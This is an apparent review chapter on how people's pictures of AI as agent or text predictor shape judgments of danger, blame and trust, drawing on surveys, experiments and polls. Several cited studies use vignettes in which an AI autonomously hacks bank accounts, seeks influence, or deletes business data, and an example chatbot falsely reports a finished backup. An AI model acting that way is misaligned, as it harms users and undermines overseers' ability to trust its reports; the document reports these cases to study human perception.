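A researcher who gave 1% for 2024 and 70% for 2100 was being consistent, because the two answers were about different systems. Respondents also disagreed a good deal more than the medians show. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12%, compared with a median of 1%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

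The two versions of the question also produced an apparent contradiction. Some participants estimated the chance by fixed dates, and the rest named the years by which it would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Among researchers who named years, the median for 90% was 2100, but those given fixed dates put the chance by 2100 at only 70%. Nobody was inconsistent, because each person answered only one version. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the people who named years could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

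Researchers were less likely than the public to think that an AI would need subjective experience to perform tasks at a human level. Most of the public thought it would need this to be a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, while most researchers did not think so for any task in the survey. This view fits the researchers' technical knowledge, and it should make them less likely to take a good conversation with an AI as evidence that it has feelings.

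Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Strong majorities of both groups thought such systems should be accountable for their actions. The groups differed more on policy. 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while 41% of researchers were in favour and 40% against.

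Field's survey weakly suggests that experts distinguish feelings from goals better than lay people do. The belief that some AIs may have welfare worth caring about correlated only weakly with the other beliefs, including those about drives and control. Among the lay people in Chen and colleagues' study, ratings of intentions and feelings rose and fell together. But the comparison is loose, because Field's survey covered the moral standing of AIs that may not exist yet, while Chen and colleagues' study covered the capacities of language models in 2024.

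### Human terms in research papers

These surveys collect considered opinions. Papers show how researchers write about AI systems when their attention is on something else, and they increasingly describe the systems in human terms. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) applied the pronoun score later used on the public's metaphors to words such as "system" and "model" in about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers. The average score rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. High-scoring sentences typically used verbs such as "learn", "decide", "struggle" and "deceive". News headlines about the papers scored higher still, but their scores showed no clear rise over time.

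Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a score for human-like wording to measure the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence. In computer science as a whole, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. Papers on ethics, dialogue systems and how models work internally were among the most likely in that collection to use such wording, so it is not confined to people selling a product.

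Ibrahim and Cheng regard the wording as a sign of deeper assumptions, such as that a model should reason in human language or that tests designed for people measure it well. They may be right, but the trend could also have other explanations, since the systems themselves have changed. "The agent decided to run the program again" describes a system in 2024 more naturally than one in 2007.

The score can also misrepresent what a writer believes. One high-scoring sentence from the news reads "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". It states the statistics picture, then adds that the models "even make things up". Its author may have a mixed theory, or may have chosen that phrase only because it is short. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason not to infer beliefs from wording. Only 29%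 of its 303 researchers, from fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, regarded current language systems as intelligent. Many of the others presumably read and write papers in which models "learn" and "understand".

A better test would compare the abstracts researchers write with their answers to Field's statements. If researchers who expect AIs to remain tools without goals write "the model decides" as often as those who expect self-preservation drives, the phrase is probably a professional habit. If they write it less often, wording would be some evidence of belief. It would then be useful to interview the researchers who deny that AIs have goals but constantly write as if they did, and ask what they mean.

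## How the beliefs change judgments of danger

The experts in Field's survey who expected AIs to have drives were more worried about catastrophe, but a survey can't show that the belief caused the worry. Some of them may have worried first and looked for reasons later. To find out whether a belief changes judgments of danger, researchers have to vary the belief themselves, by describing an AI one way to some people and another way to others, and then compare how dangerous each group thinks AI is.

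### Four experiments with an imaginary assistant

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. All the participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The descriptions differed in whether Corion was sentient and whether it was autonomous, meaning able to govern itself. Of the two, autonomy is closer to the agent picture, because the autonomous Corion chose its own goals.

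In Experiment 1, half of the participants read seven statements about an autonomous Corion, for example that it could turn itself on at any time. They also read that when a cool breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion could never turn itself on, and that it stayed off after the breeze until it had a new calculation to do. Both groups then read about a workday when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

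Finally, the participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", measured perceived harm, and three others measured support for bans on advanced AI.

Experiment 2 used the same design for sentience, so the breeze gave Corion either intense pleasure or no feeling. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the descriptions into four versions of Corion: autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 was about twice as large as Experiment 3 and left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they brought in ideas people already had.

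| Experiment | People | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Autonomy and bans | Sentience and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher | Not tested | More support |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less support |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

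Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. This is the most consistent result about danger, but the effect was small.

### The size of the autonomy effect

In Experiment 1, the people who read about an autonomous Corion rated AI about half a point more harmful on the seven-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues express this as Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between two groups with the usual spread of answers:

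*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Here *d* was 0.28, so the two groups' answers overlapped heavily. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read about an autonomous Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. The description had a far larger effect on how autonomous people thought Corion was. Those who had read about an autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 in the other group (*d* = 3.20).

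For Experiment 4, the paper reports a partial eta squared of .003, meaning autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in harm ratings left after the analysis set aside the effects of sentience. That is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.11, and the random comparison would favour the autonomous group only 53% of the time. Experiment 3 falls in between, with a *d* of about 0.24.

The largest experiment found the smallest effect. The average effect across the three, weighted by the number of participants, is about 0.16. The decline from one experiment to the next could be due to chance. The news could also have changed people's minds before Experiment 3, which took place after the release of ChatGPT. People who have already read a lot about AI may learn less from a paragraph about Corion.

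None of the experiments had a neutral group that read nothing about autonomy, so the difference might arise because an autonomous assistant alarms people or because an assistant that can't turn itself on reassures them. Testing the hypothesis about misses and false alarms requires separating these two effects, because under that hypothesis the agent picture causes one kind of error and the statistics picture causes the other. The Corion without autonomy is also a poor stand-in for the statistics picture, because participants didn't read that it predicts text, and its description would also fit a simple device such as a pocket calculator.

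The effect also does not show that anyone was biased. Participants read, as fact, that Corion could drop its work and choose new goals. An office manager would have good reason to be more careful with such an assistant than with one that waits for instructions. Generalizing from one assistant to "Robots/AIs" is harder to justify, although some participants may have taken Corion as evidence of what AI can now do.

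### Sentience and support for bans

Sentience raised perceived harm in Experiment 2 by about as much as autonomy had in Experiment 1 (*d* = 0.32), but had no clear effect in the two larger experiments. The most likely reason is that people infer autonomy from sentience. Participants in Experiment 2 read nothing about whether Corion could govern itself, but those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher out of 100. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants read whether Corion was autonomous, so they had less to infer. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 also suggested that sentience makes AI seem more harmful by making it seem more autonomous.

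If this is right, Lemoine's critics, by denying that LaMDA had feelings, could unintentionally make people less worried about what such systems might do. People would then be confusing feelings with goals. But Pauketat and colleagues consider two other explanations for the change between experiments: the arrival of ChatGPT and the labels in Experiment 3. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because Experiment 4 removed them and sentience still had no clear effect on perceived harm.

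Sentience increased support for bans in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. With effects this small and this many measures, some of the changes may be due to chance. Autonomy never had a clear effect on support for bans, even though people who thought AI more harmful were more likely to support them, with correlations between .45 and .58.

The experiments are only weak evidence that fear of AI doesn't easily turn into support for bans, though that may be true. If fear raised support as strongly as the correlation in Experiment 4 suggests, a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in perceived harm would raise support by about 0.06. The margin of error in that experiment was about 0.10, so it could easily have missed the effect. The questions were also an odd way to test whether fear leads to support for bans. One asked about a global ban on developing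 "AI-enhanced humans" and another about a ban on developing AI sentience. Someone alarmed by an assistant that sets its own goals might want a law about such assistants but see no reason to ban either of those things. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research.

### A chatbot that gives investment advice

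Corion was imaginary, and the questions were about AI in general, but people who use a chatbot have to judge whether it is safe to do what it suggests. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied this judgment in 1,256 people, most of them American, who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser recommended an investment, and participants rated the risk of following the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

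The researchers randomly varied three features of the chatbot. Its picture showed either a computer or a man, its name was either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and its writing style was either friendly and human or machine-like. Participants also rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted its competence ("cognitive trust"), how much they trusted its goodwill ("affective trust") and how much they knew about finance.

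Overall, people who found the chatbot more human thought its advice slightly riskier, although according to the abstract, seeming human reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. Each extra point of human-likeness went with a rise of 0.084 points in perceived risk, so the difference between the lowest and highest ratings of human-likeness would correspond to only half a point of risk.

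That small rise is the sum of two opposing relationships. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying these gives the path through trust, and the rest of the relationship runs the other way:

0.218 × (−0.320) + 0.154 = −0.070 + 0.154 = 0.084

People who found David human were more likely to think him competent, and thinking him competent went with feeling safer with his advice. Apart from this link, finding him human went with feeling less safe. Reani and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that a nearly human machine can be unsettling or that a warm tone in a financial adviser can sound like a sales pitch. Affective trust went with slightly higher perceived risk in one analysis and had no reliable relationship with it in another.

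Among people who said they knew little about finance, those who found the chatbot more human thought its advice slightly less risky, if anything (−0.051). Among people who said they knew a lot, those who found it more human thought its advice riskier (0.101). Each figure is the sum of the path through cognitive trust and the remaining relationship. The path through trust was stronger among novices (−0.093) than among knowledgeable people (−0.060). The remaining relationship ran in the opposite direction and was clear among knowledgeable people (0.161), but too weak to distinguish from zero among novices (0.042).

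Reani and colleagues assigned the chatbot designs at random, but the designs only slightly affected how human the chatbot seemed. The writing style made the most difference, about 0.3 points out of 7, while the name made almost none. The eight designs produced no reliable differences in either kind of trust. The evidence about trust and risk therefore comes from comparing people who differed in how human they found the chatbot, which doesn't establish that making a chatbot seem more human makes people careless. Some people may be inclined both to trust machines and to see them as human, or may rate a chatbot as more human because its advice impressed them.

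Seeming human is also only one part of seeming to be an agent. A participant could find David's conversation natural without thinking that he wanted anything. The study measured how a system's human manner relates to caution, whereas the Corion experiments measured the effect of saying that a system sets its own goals.

### Fearing AI and trusting a chatbot

Together, the two studies suggest how the agent picture could make someone more afraid of AI in general but less careful with the chatbot she uses. If AIs have aims of their own, future ones might act against people, and no one can be sure of controlling them. But an AI with aims can also be helpful, and a chatbot that seems to understand a request and try hard to meet it looks like a competent colleague. An office manager might therefore support strict laws on AI and still give her chatbot access to the payroll.

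These attitudes are compatible. A dog owner can think that dogs are dangerous enough to need a leash law and still let her own dog sleep next to the baby. She may be right about her dog, but her confidence may come from its affectionate manner rather than from anything that predicts whether it bites. Likewise, a chatbot's manner is weak evidence of whether its reports of finished work are true.

Older research suggests that a person's situation matters too. Reani and colleagues describe a study by Kim and McGill in which gambling machines had human eyes. The eyes made gambling seem riskier to people who felt they had little power and less risky to people who felt they had a lot. If AI systems work the same way, a worker whose employer is installing an AI agent may find its human manner threatening, while the executive who ordered it may find the same manner reassuring. Applying the finding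 to AI is only a guess, because the study's participants weren't judging language models.

The idea that the same person fears AI in general but trusts a particular assistant is also an inference, because the two experiments used different people, systems and questions. To test it directly, researchers could have people read either that an assistant pursues its own goals or that it follows instructions, and then work with it for an hour. They would then ask participants how harmful they think AI is in general and, separately, whether they would let this assistant send emails without checking them. If seeing the assistant as an agent increases both general fear and trust in that assistant, the people who read about goals should rate AI as more harmful and be more willing to let the assistant send emails unchecked.

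### What polls say about danger

Many Americans expressed fear of AI in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll the same month, reported in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63% saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, including 20% who saw a "significant risk" and 17% who thought extinction "almost certain".

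These figures are very weak evidence of what people think AI is, because members of the public, like the experts, can fear a catastrophe without thinking of AI as an agent. For example, they might fear that a government will put a faulty system in charge of missiles.

Two polls came closer to separating fear of what AI might do on its own from fear of its misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When the Quinnipiac University Poll had people choose between two concerns, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% of Americans must have been concerned about it but not chosen autonomous agents as the greater worry.

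Even the answer "autonomous AI agents" is ambiguous, because "agent" is also the industry's name for a product that carries out tasks. A person who believes such products only predict text could still worry about one that deletes hospital records without being told to. The 52% who worried more about human misuse may also have worried about autonomous agents.

Pollsters more often ask how fast AI should develop and who should control it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in October, and that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can want that control whether they think of AI as a tool or as an agent.

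Polls rarely ask what AI is like, but one from late May and early June asked about its competence. YouGov (2026) reports that 43% of Americans said AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than humans', and 21% said they were about the same. Thinking poorly of AI's reasoning evidently doesn't rule out being afraid of it, since 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents told the same pollster that AI was advancing too quickly.

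People may also be overconfident about their understanding of AI. In March 2025, 67% of adults told CBS News (2025) that they felt they had a good understanding of it. Five months later, in the poll by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, only 28% said that a chatbot guesses which words should come next. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 39% would have felt that they understood AI while choosing a wrong account of how a chatbot responds. The samples were different, and understanding AI involves more than that one fact, but people's feeling that they understand AI is a poor guide to what they believe about how it works.

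Fear can also change for reasons unrelated to beliefs about how AI works. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worried about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same new products in those years, so if more capable systems had made everyone see AI as an agent and fear it as a result, conservatives should have become more worried too. Political loyalties or the news each group follows seem to explain the difference better, although liberals' beliefs about AI may also have changed more than conservatives' did.

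Small differences in a poll's answer choices can affect its results as much as these beliefs do. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while a Quinnipiac University poll found 53%. Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. The questions also differed, since Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about society in general.

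### A shifted judgment and a wrong one

The experiments measured whether a description or an impression goes with higher or lower ratings of danger, not whether those ratings were mistaken. They therefore don't test the hypothesis that the statistics picture causes misses and the agent picture causes false alarms. Pauketat's participants couldn't be right or wrong about Corion, which doesn't exist, and Reani and colleagues didn't compare the risk ratings with how risky the recommended investments were. The polls don't measure accuracy either. As Talking Points Memo remarks about the extinction figures, majority opinion isn't a good proxy for reality on this subject.

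More suspicion can lead to more or fewer mistakes, depending on how common danger is. In an invented example, two groups of reviewers read 100 reports about an AI agent and flag those they think describe dangerous behaviour. The first group has read that the agent only predicts text, and the second group has read that it has goals.

| Reviewers read that the agent | Dangerous reports flagged | Harmless reports flagged | Errors if 20 of the 100 are dangerous | Errors if 80 of the 100 are dangerous |
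|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only predicts text | 50% | 10% | 10 misses + 8 false alarms = 18 | 40 misses + 2 false alarms = 42 |
| Has goals | 74% | 26% | 5 misses + 21 false alarms = 26 | 21 misses + 5 false alarms = 26 |

The second description makes reviewers flag more cases, both dangerous and harmless. That increases their errors where danger is rare and reduces them where it is common. A simple error count also gives false alarms and misses equal weight. If a miss does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, the more suspicious group does better even where danger is rare, with a weighted error total of 71 compared with 108 for the other group.

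Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate suspicion from the ability to tell cases apart. They calculate

sensitivity = *z*(share of dangerous cases flagged) − *z*(share of harmless cases flagged)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who flags dangerous and harmless cases equally often has a sensitivity of zero. For the first group it is 0 − (−1.28), and for the second it is 0.64 − (−0.64), so both have a sensitivity of about 1.3. The second description has made the reviewers quicker to flag a report without making them any better or worse at recognising danger.

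If a description changed real reviewers' judgments only as much as autonomy changed ratings of Corion, the first group would flag 56% of the dangerous reports instead of 50%, and 13% of the harmless ones instead of 10%. That difference might matter to a company that reviews a million reports a year, but it would be hard to notice in one reviewer. The comparison also assumes that fear of AI in general carries over to judgments of particular incidents, which the investment study gives some reason to doubt.

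The evidence supports at most part of the hypothesis. People seem to become slightly more afraid of AI in general when they believe that an AI is autonomous than when they believe it isn't, which could produce false alarms or prevent misses. But when people use a system and know little about the subject, an impression of humanity may make them less afraid because the system seems competent. The agent picture would then cause misses. Neither study tested the statistics picture by telling people that a system only predicts text, so neither shows whether hearing that makes people overlook danger.

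Neither study tested a mixed theory either. Corion can have both autonomy and sentience without contradiction, and no participant read that it had no goals but also wanted something. The invented reviewers can still illustrate what to expect if a person alternates between the two pictures. Someone who judges half the reports like the first group and half like the second would flag 62% of the dangerous reports and 18% of the harmless ones. Her sensitivity would be about 1.2, only slightly worse than if she kept to one picture. The greater problem would be unfairness, because she would flag about a quarter of the dangerous reports on one day but not on another.

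Researchers can show that a judgment is mistaken only when they know the truth. Reani and colleagues mention research that met this condition, in which people found AI-written medical advice more trustworthy than doctors' advice whether or not the AI's advice was correct. But trusting a wrong answer isn't the same as overlooking dangerous behaviour, and the result doesn't link the mistake to either picture of language models.

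A suitable experiment would use reports from test systems whose builders know what each agent did and what would have happened if nobody had stopped it. Each reviewer would first read an introduction saying that the agent only predicts text, that it has goals, both, or neither. Comparing the other groups with the group told neither would show whether the first description reassures people or the second alarms them. The group told both would come closest to holding a mixed theory, provided that the researchers checked afterwards whether its members had believed both statements or explained one away. If each person gave a single rating, detecting a difference as small as the average effect in the Corion experiments would take about 600 people in each group. If each person judged several dozen reports, the experiment would need fewer people, and the researchers could calculate each reviewer's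 misses and false alarms separately.

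## How the beliefs change blame and trust

Blame matters to oversight because it determines who has to fix a fault. If the office manager blames the developer for the missing backup, she may complain and get the fault corrected, whereas if she blames the chatbot, she may switch to another one, and nobody will ask the developer why the first makes false reports. Trust matters earlier because it determines what she checks. If she trusts the message "backup complete", she won't open the folder to see whether the backup is there.

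### A bank hack with two suspects

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on blame with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. In the base story, a user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He says nothing about crime, but the AI decides the best way is to hack hundreds of bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first experiment rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so participants could blame both heavily.

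Participants rated the AI as more causal than the user (80.4 against 42.2) and more blameworthy (78.4 against 45). Their explanations most often mentioned intention or foresight (26%), followed by autonomy (20%). But they had read a story in which the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". The result shows that participants treated the AI as an agent when a story described it as one, but not how they would judge a real incident whose cause nobody knows yet.

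The second experiment varied who chose what:

| Version of the story | User's causality | AI's causality | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chooses the goal, AI chooses the means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When Brown ordered the hack, the ranking reversed, although the AI still carried it out. In the last version, Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence. Safety researchers worry a great deal about this kind of power-seeking, but it did not significantly change the ratings. Just over 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a rise of about 8 points in the AI's causality rating. Still, participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the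 AI chose the harmful act, and much less about whether it had ambitions of its own.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports a similar shift among 300 adults who read about an unjust legal decision. As the AI's part grew from finding documents to doing most of the analysis, the responsibility participants assigned to the human reviewer fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The reviewer also had less power to intervene when the AI did more, so participants had a good reason to hold her less responsible.

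### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado's third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI made the request and Brown did the hacking. Combining it with the second experiment gives a causality rating for a person and for an AI in each part:

| Part in the story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82 | 56 |
| Carries out the order to hack | 84 | 62 |
| Asks only for money | 51 | 27 |
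| Is asked for money and chooses to hack | 93 | 80 |

The person's rating is 13 to 26 points higher in every row, even when the AI chose to commit the crime. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free. A man ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so his obedience implies that he shares the aim, while an AI may seem to have had no choice. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments recruited their participants separately, and those in the role swap were about seven years older on average. But the gap is large and consistent.

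An average near the middle of the scale can also hide disagreement. When the AI hacked the bank on Brown's orders, participants gave it an average blame rating of 47, with a standard deviation of 33. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many participants must have chosen very low or very high numbers. Perhaps some saw the AI as a tool and others saw it as a culprit. That would be a disagreement between people, and the experiment can't show whether anyone held both views.

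### Blame for the parts of one system

In the fifth experiment, participants read that an AI agent typically combines a language model, which interprets a request and works out the steps, with an "agentic tool", which carries them out. In the story, the language model turned Brown's request for money into a plan to hack the bank and directed the tool, which stole the credentials and transferred the money.

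Participants rated the tool as more causal than the language model (78.4 against 68.7) and more blameworthy (79.3 against 69.9). When Brown had ordered the hack himself, they rated the two similarly.

This is only weak evidence that people can apply the two pictures to different parts of one system, treating the language model as a producer of text and the tool as the agent. A responsibility rating of 69 out of 100 is high for something that merely predicts text, and nobody asked participants whether either part had goals. Carro and Lagnado offer the simpler explanation that people blame the part closest to the harm, as they do when one person gives instructions to another. The story's wording may also have contributed, since only one part was called "agentic", and that part was described as acting "autonomously".

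If people do divide systems this way, they roughly reverse the roles of the two parts. In the story, as in most real agents, the language model chooses the steps and the software around it executes them. Someone who blamed the tool might cut off its access to the bank. That would help, but the model would still respond to a request for money by planning a theft, and it could do the same with another tool.

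Dividing the AI also seems to have made the user look less responsible. Brown's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment. Part of the drop may be because Brown said in the second experiment that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and the later story left this out. But the first experiment left it out too, and his rating there was 42, so the omission doesn't account for most of the drop. The paper also reports that the division lowered the AI's own rating from 79.5 to 68.7. However, 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the tool was rated almost the same as the undivided AI.

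### Whether blaming the AI shields its makers

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's priority list for Covid vaccines included some administrators and remote workers but only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts that the centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", which suggests that the explanation had shifted at least some of the blame to the algorithm.

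Freire and colleagues worry that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". *Rethinking personhood and agency* raises a similar concern about users, who might follow a doubtful recommendation and say afterwards that "the system decided". An AI can't pay compensation or redesign itself, so blaming only the AI puts no pressure on anyone who could prevent the next failure. The argument assumes that people blame an AI's makers less when they blame the AI more.

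Joo found some support for that assumption. In early 2022, 180 people read about wrongs committed by AI systems, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Each one-point increase in how much mind people saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. But the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for at least one other party. The result is also a correlation, and it shows a small effect on a party that received little of the responsibility.

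Carro and Lagnado removed the fixed total. Their fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the story, again with a separate scale for each party:

| Blame (0 to 100) | User orders the hack | User asks only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

When the AI chose to hack the bank, people blamed it more, but they didn't blame the developer any less. The developer's blame rating was 4 points higher in this version, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it was well above the AI's. The paper's discussion describes the AI as significantly more blameworthy than the developer in this version, but its tables show the reverse.

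Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer drew responsibility away from the user, whose causality rating was 38 compared with 51 in the second experiment. This conclusion is less convincing, because the story about the developer also left out the political campaign, and 38 is close to Brown's rating of 42 in the first experiment.

The result for the developer is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out. It is weaker evidence that companies can't deflect blame onto their AI. Participants read that the developer had neglected its safety tests and that it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. After a real incident, the public may not learn such facts for months, if ever, and the company may be the main source of information. The developer's conduct also differed between versions of the story. In the version where Brown ordered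 the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could plan attacks on banks and had released it anyway.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave people a choice closer to the one a court faces. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in stories of accidental harm. In one, an AI system deletes a business's data, and the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that offers it (the deployer). Thirty-six percent of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They then learned that an AI can't bear legal fault, and they divided the fault again without it.

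If jurors saw the AI as the deployer's responsibility, they would have moved its share of the blame to the deployer. But in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share rose, whether or not the deployer's share also rose. Many jurors may have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 cases the victim or the user received more than scaling would explain. One juror first gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%. If a court deducted the victim's share from damages of $100,000, the victim would receive $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the AI's share had gone to the deployer.

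In two of the four stories, the researchers gave the deployer no part in the harm, so jurors had some reason not to assign the deployer the AI's share of the blame. Those stories account for at most 25 of the 71 judgments. In the remaining judgments, some of the blame directed at the AI seems not to have reached the company behind it.

Seeing AI as an agent may not be why jurors blamed it. Jurors who saw more capacity for planning and self-control in the AI systems they use were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories (a correlation of 0.12, which could be due to chance). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no separate blame for the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

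Seeing an AI as a mere tool can also keep people from blaming its maker. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people judged mistakes made by two-member teams at a bank. In one experiment, people rated the employee's responsibility at about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the teammate was an AI, and between 51 and 54 when it was another person. The less freedom to act they saw in the AI, the more responsible they held the employee. People did the same when they imagined themselves as the employee. Unsurprisingly, people don't give software half the blame, and the scale offered no way to blame the AI's developer. But employers and investigators can leave the developer out just as easily, and then the statistics picture leads people to blame whoever was using the system.

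The worry about shielding is therefore justified, but in a narrower form than usual. People who know that a developer was negligent will blame it, whatever they think of the AI. When they don't know what the developer did, or aren't asked about it, either picture of the AI can lead them to excuse the developer. All of these judgments are about invented cases, and most came from people recruited online, who had no money at stake and didn't have to deliberate with other jurors.

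### Taking a model's advice

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, measured trust partly by what people did. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the new participants' initial answers. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time, which left their accuracy almost unchanged at 63%.

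The same people rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and deciding, and averaged 59 on a scale from 1 to 100. The other ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, and averaged 12. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice considerably more often. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often, after controlling for the intelligence ratings. The researchers suggest that a system with emotions may seem biased or unpredictable, but they didn't test this.

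These ratings, like those in Chen and colleagues' survey, are weak evidence that people hold the agent picture, because participants weren't asked whether ChatGPT wants anything for itself. Someone who saw it as a brilliant schemer could rate its intelligence highly and still have reason to distrust its advice. The results are also correlations, so people may have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because they already trusted it.

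People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were, if anything, less likely to follow its advice (−0.10). *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)* describes a similar gap between what people say and what they do. Participants preferred a language model's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they donated.

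Trust may also depend on the topic. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found across more than 2,000 interactions that people trusted a model more when it seemed warm and seemed to understand them. These effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationships. Believing that a chatbot has feelings might therefore lead people to trust its answers about geography less and its advice about a marriage more.

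For oversight, it matters whether people trust a system less when it deserves less trust. In the population experiment, participants weren't told which answers were right, and those who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to take it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such feedback. Participants discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the correct answer (the helpful model) or always for the wrong one (the unhelpful model). A fifth conversation, in which the model could argue for either answer, tested how much people still relied on it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that information, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones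 and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case, which means that four conversations with a model that was always wrong had not taught these participants to doubt it.

The office manager won't know whether her backups work until she needs one. She could test them by restoring a few files every month, without first having to decide whether the chatbot has a mind.

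## Judging a report of dangerous AI behaviour

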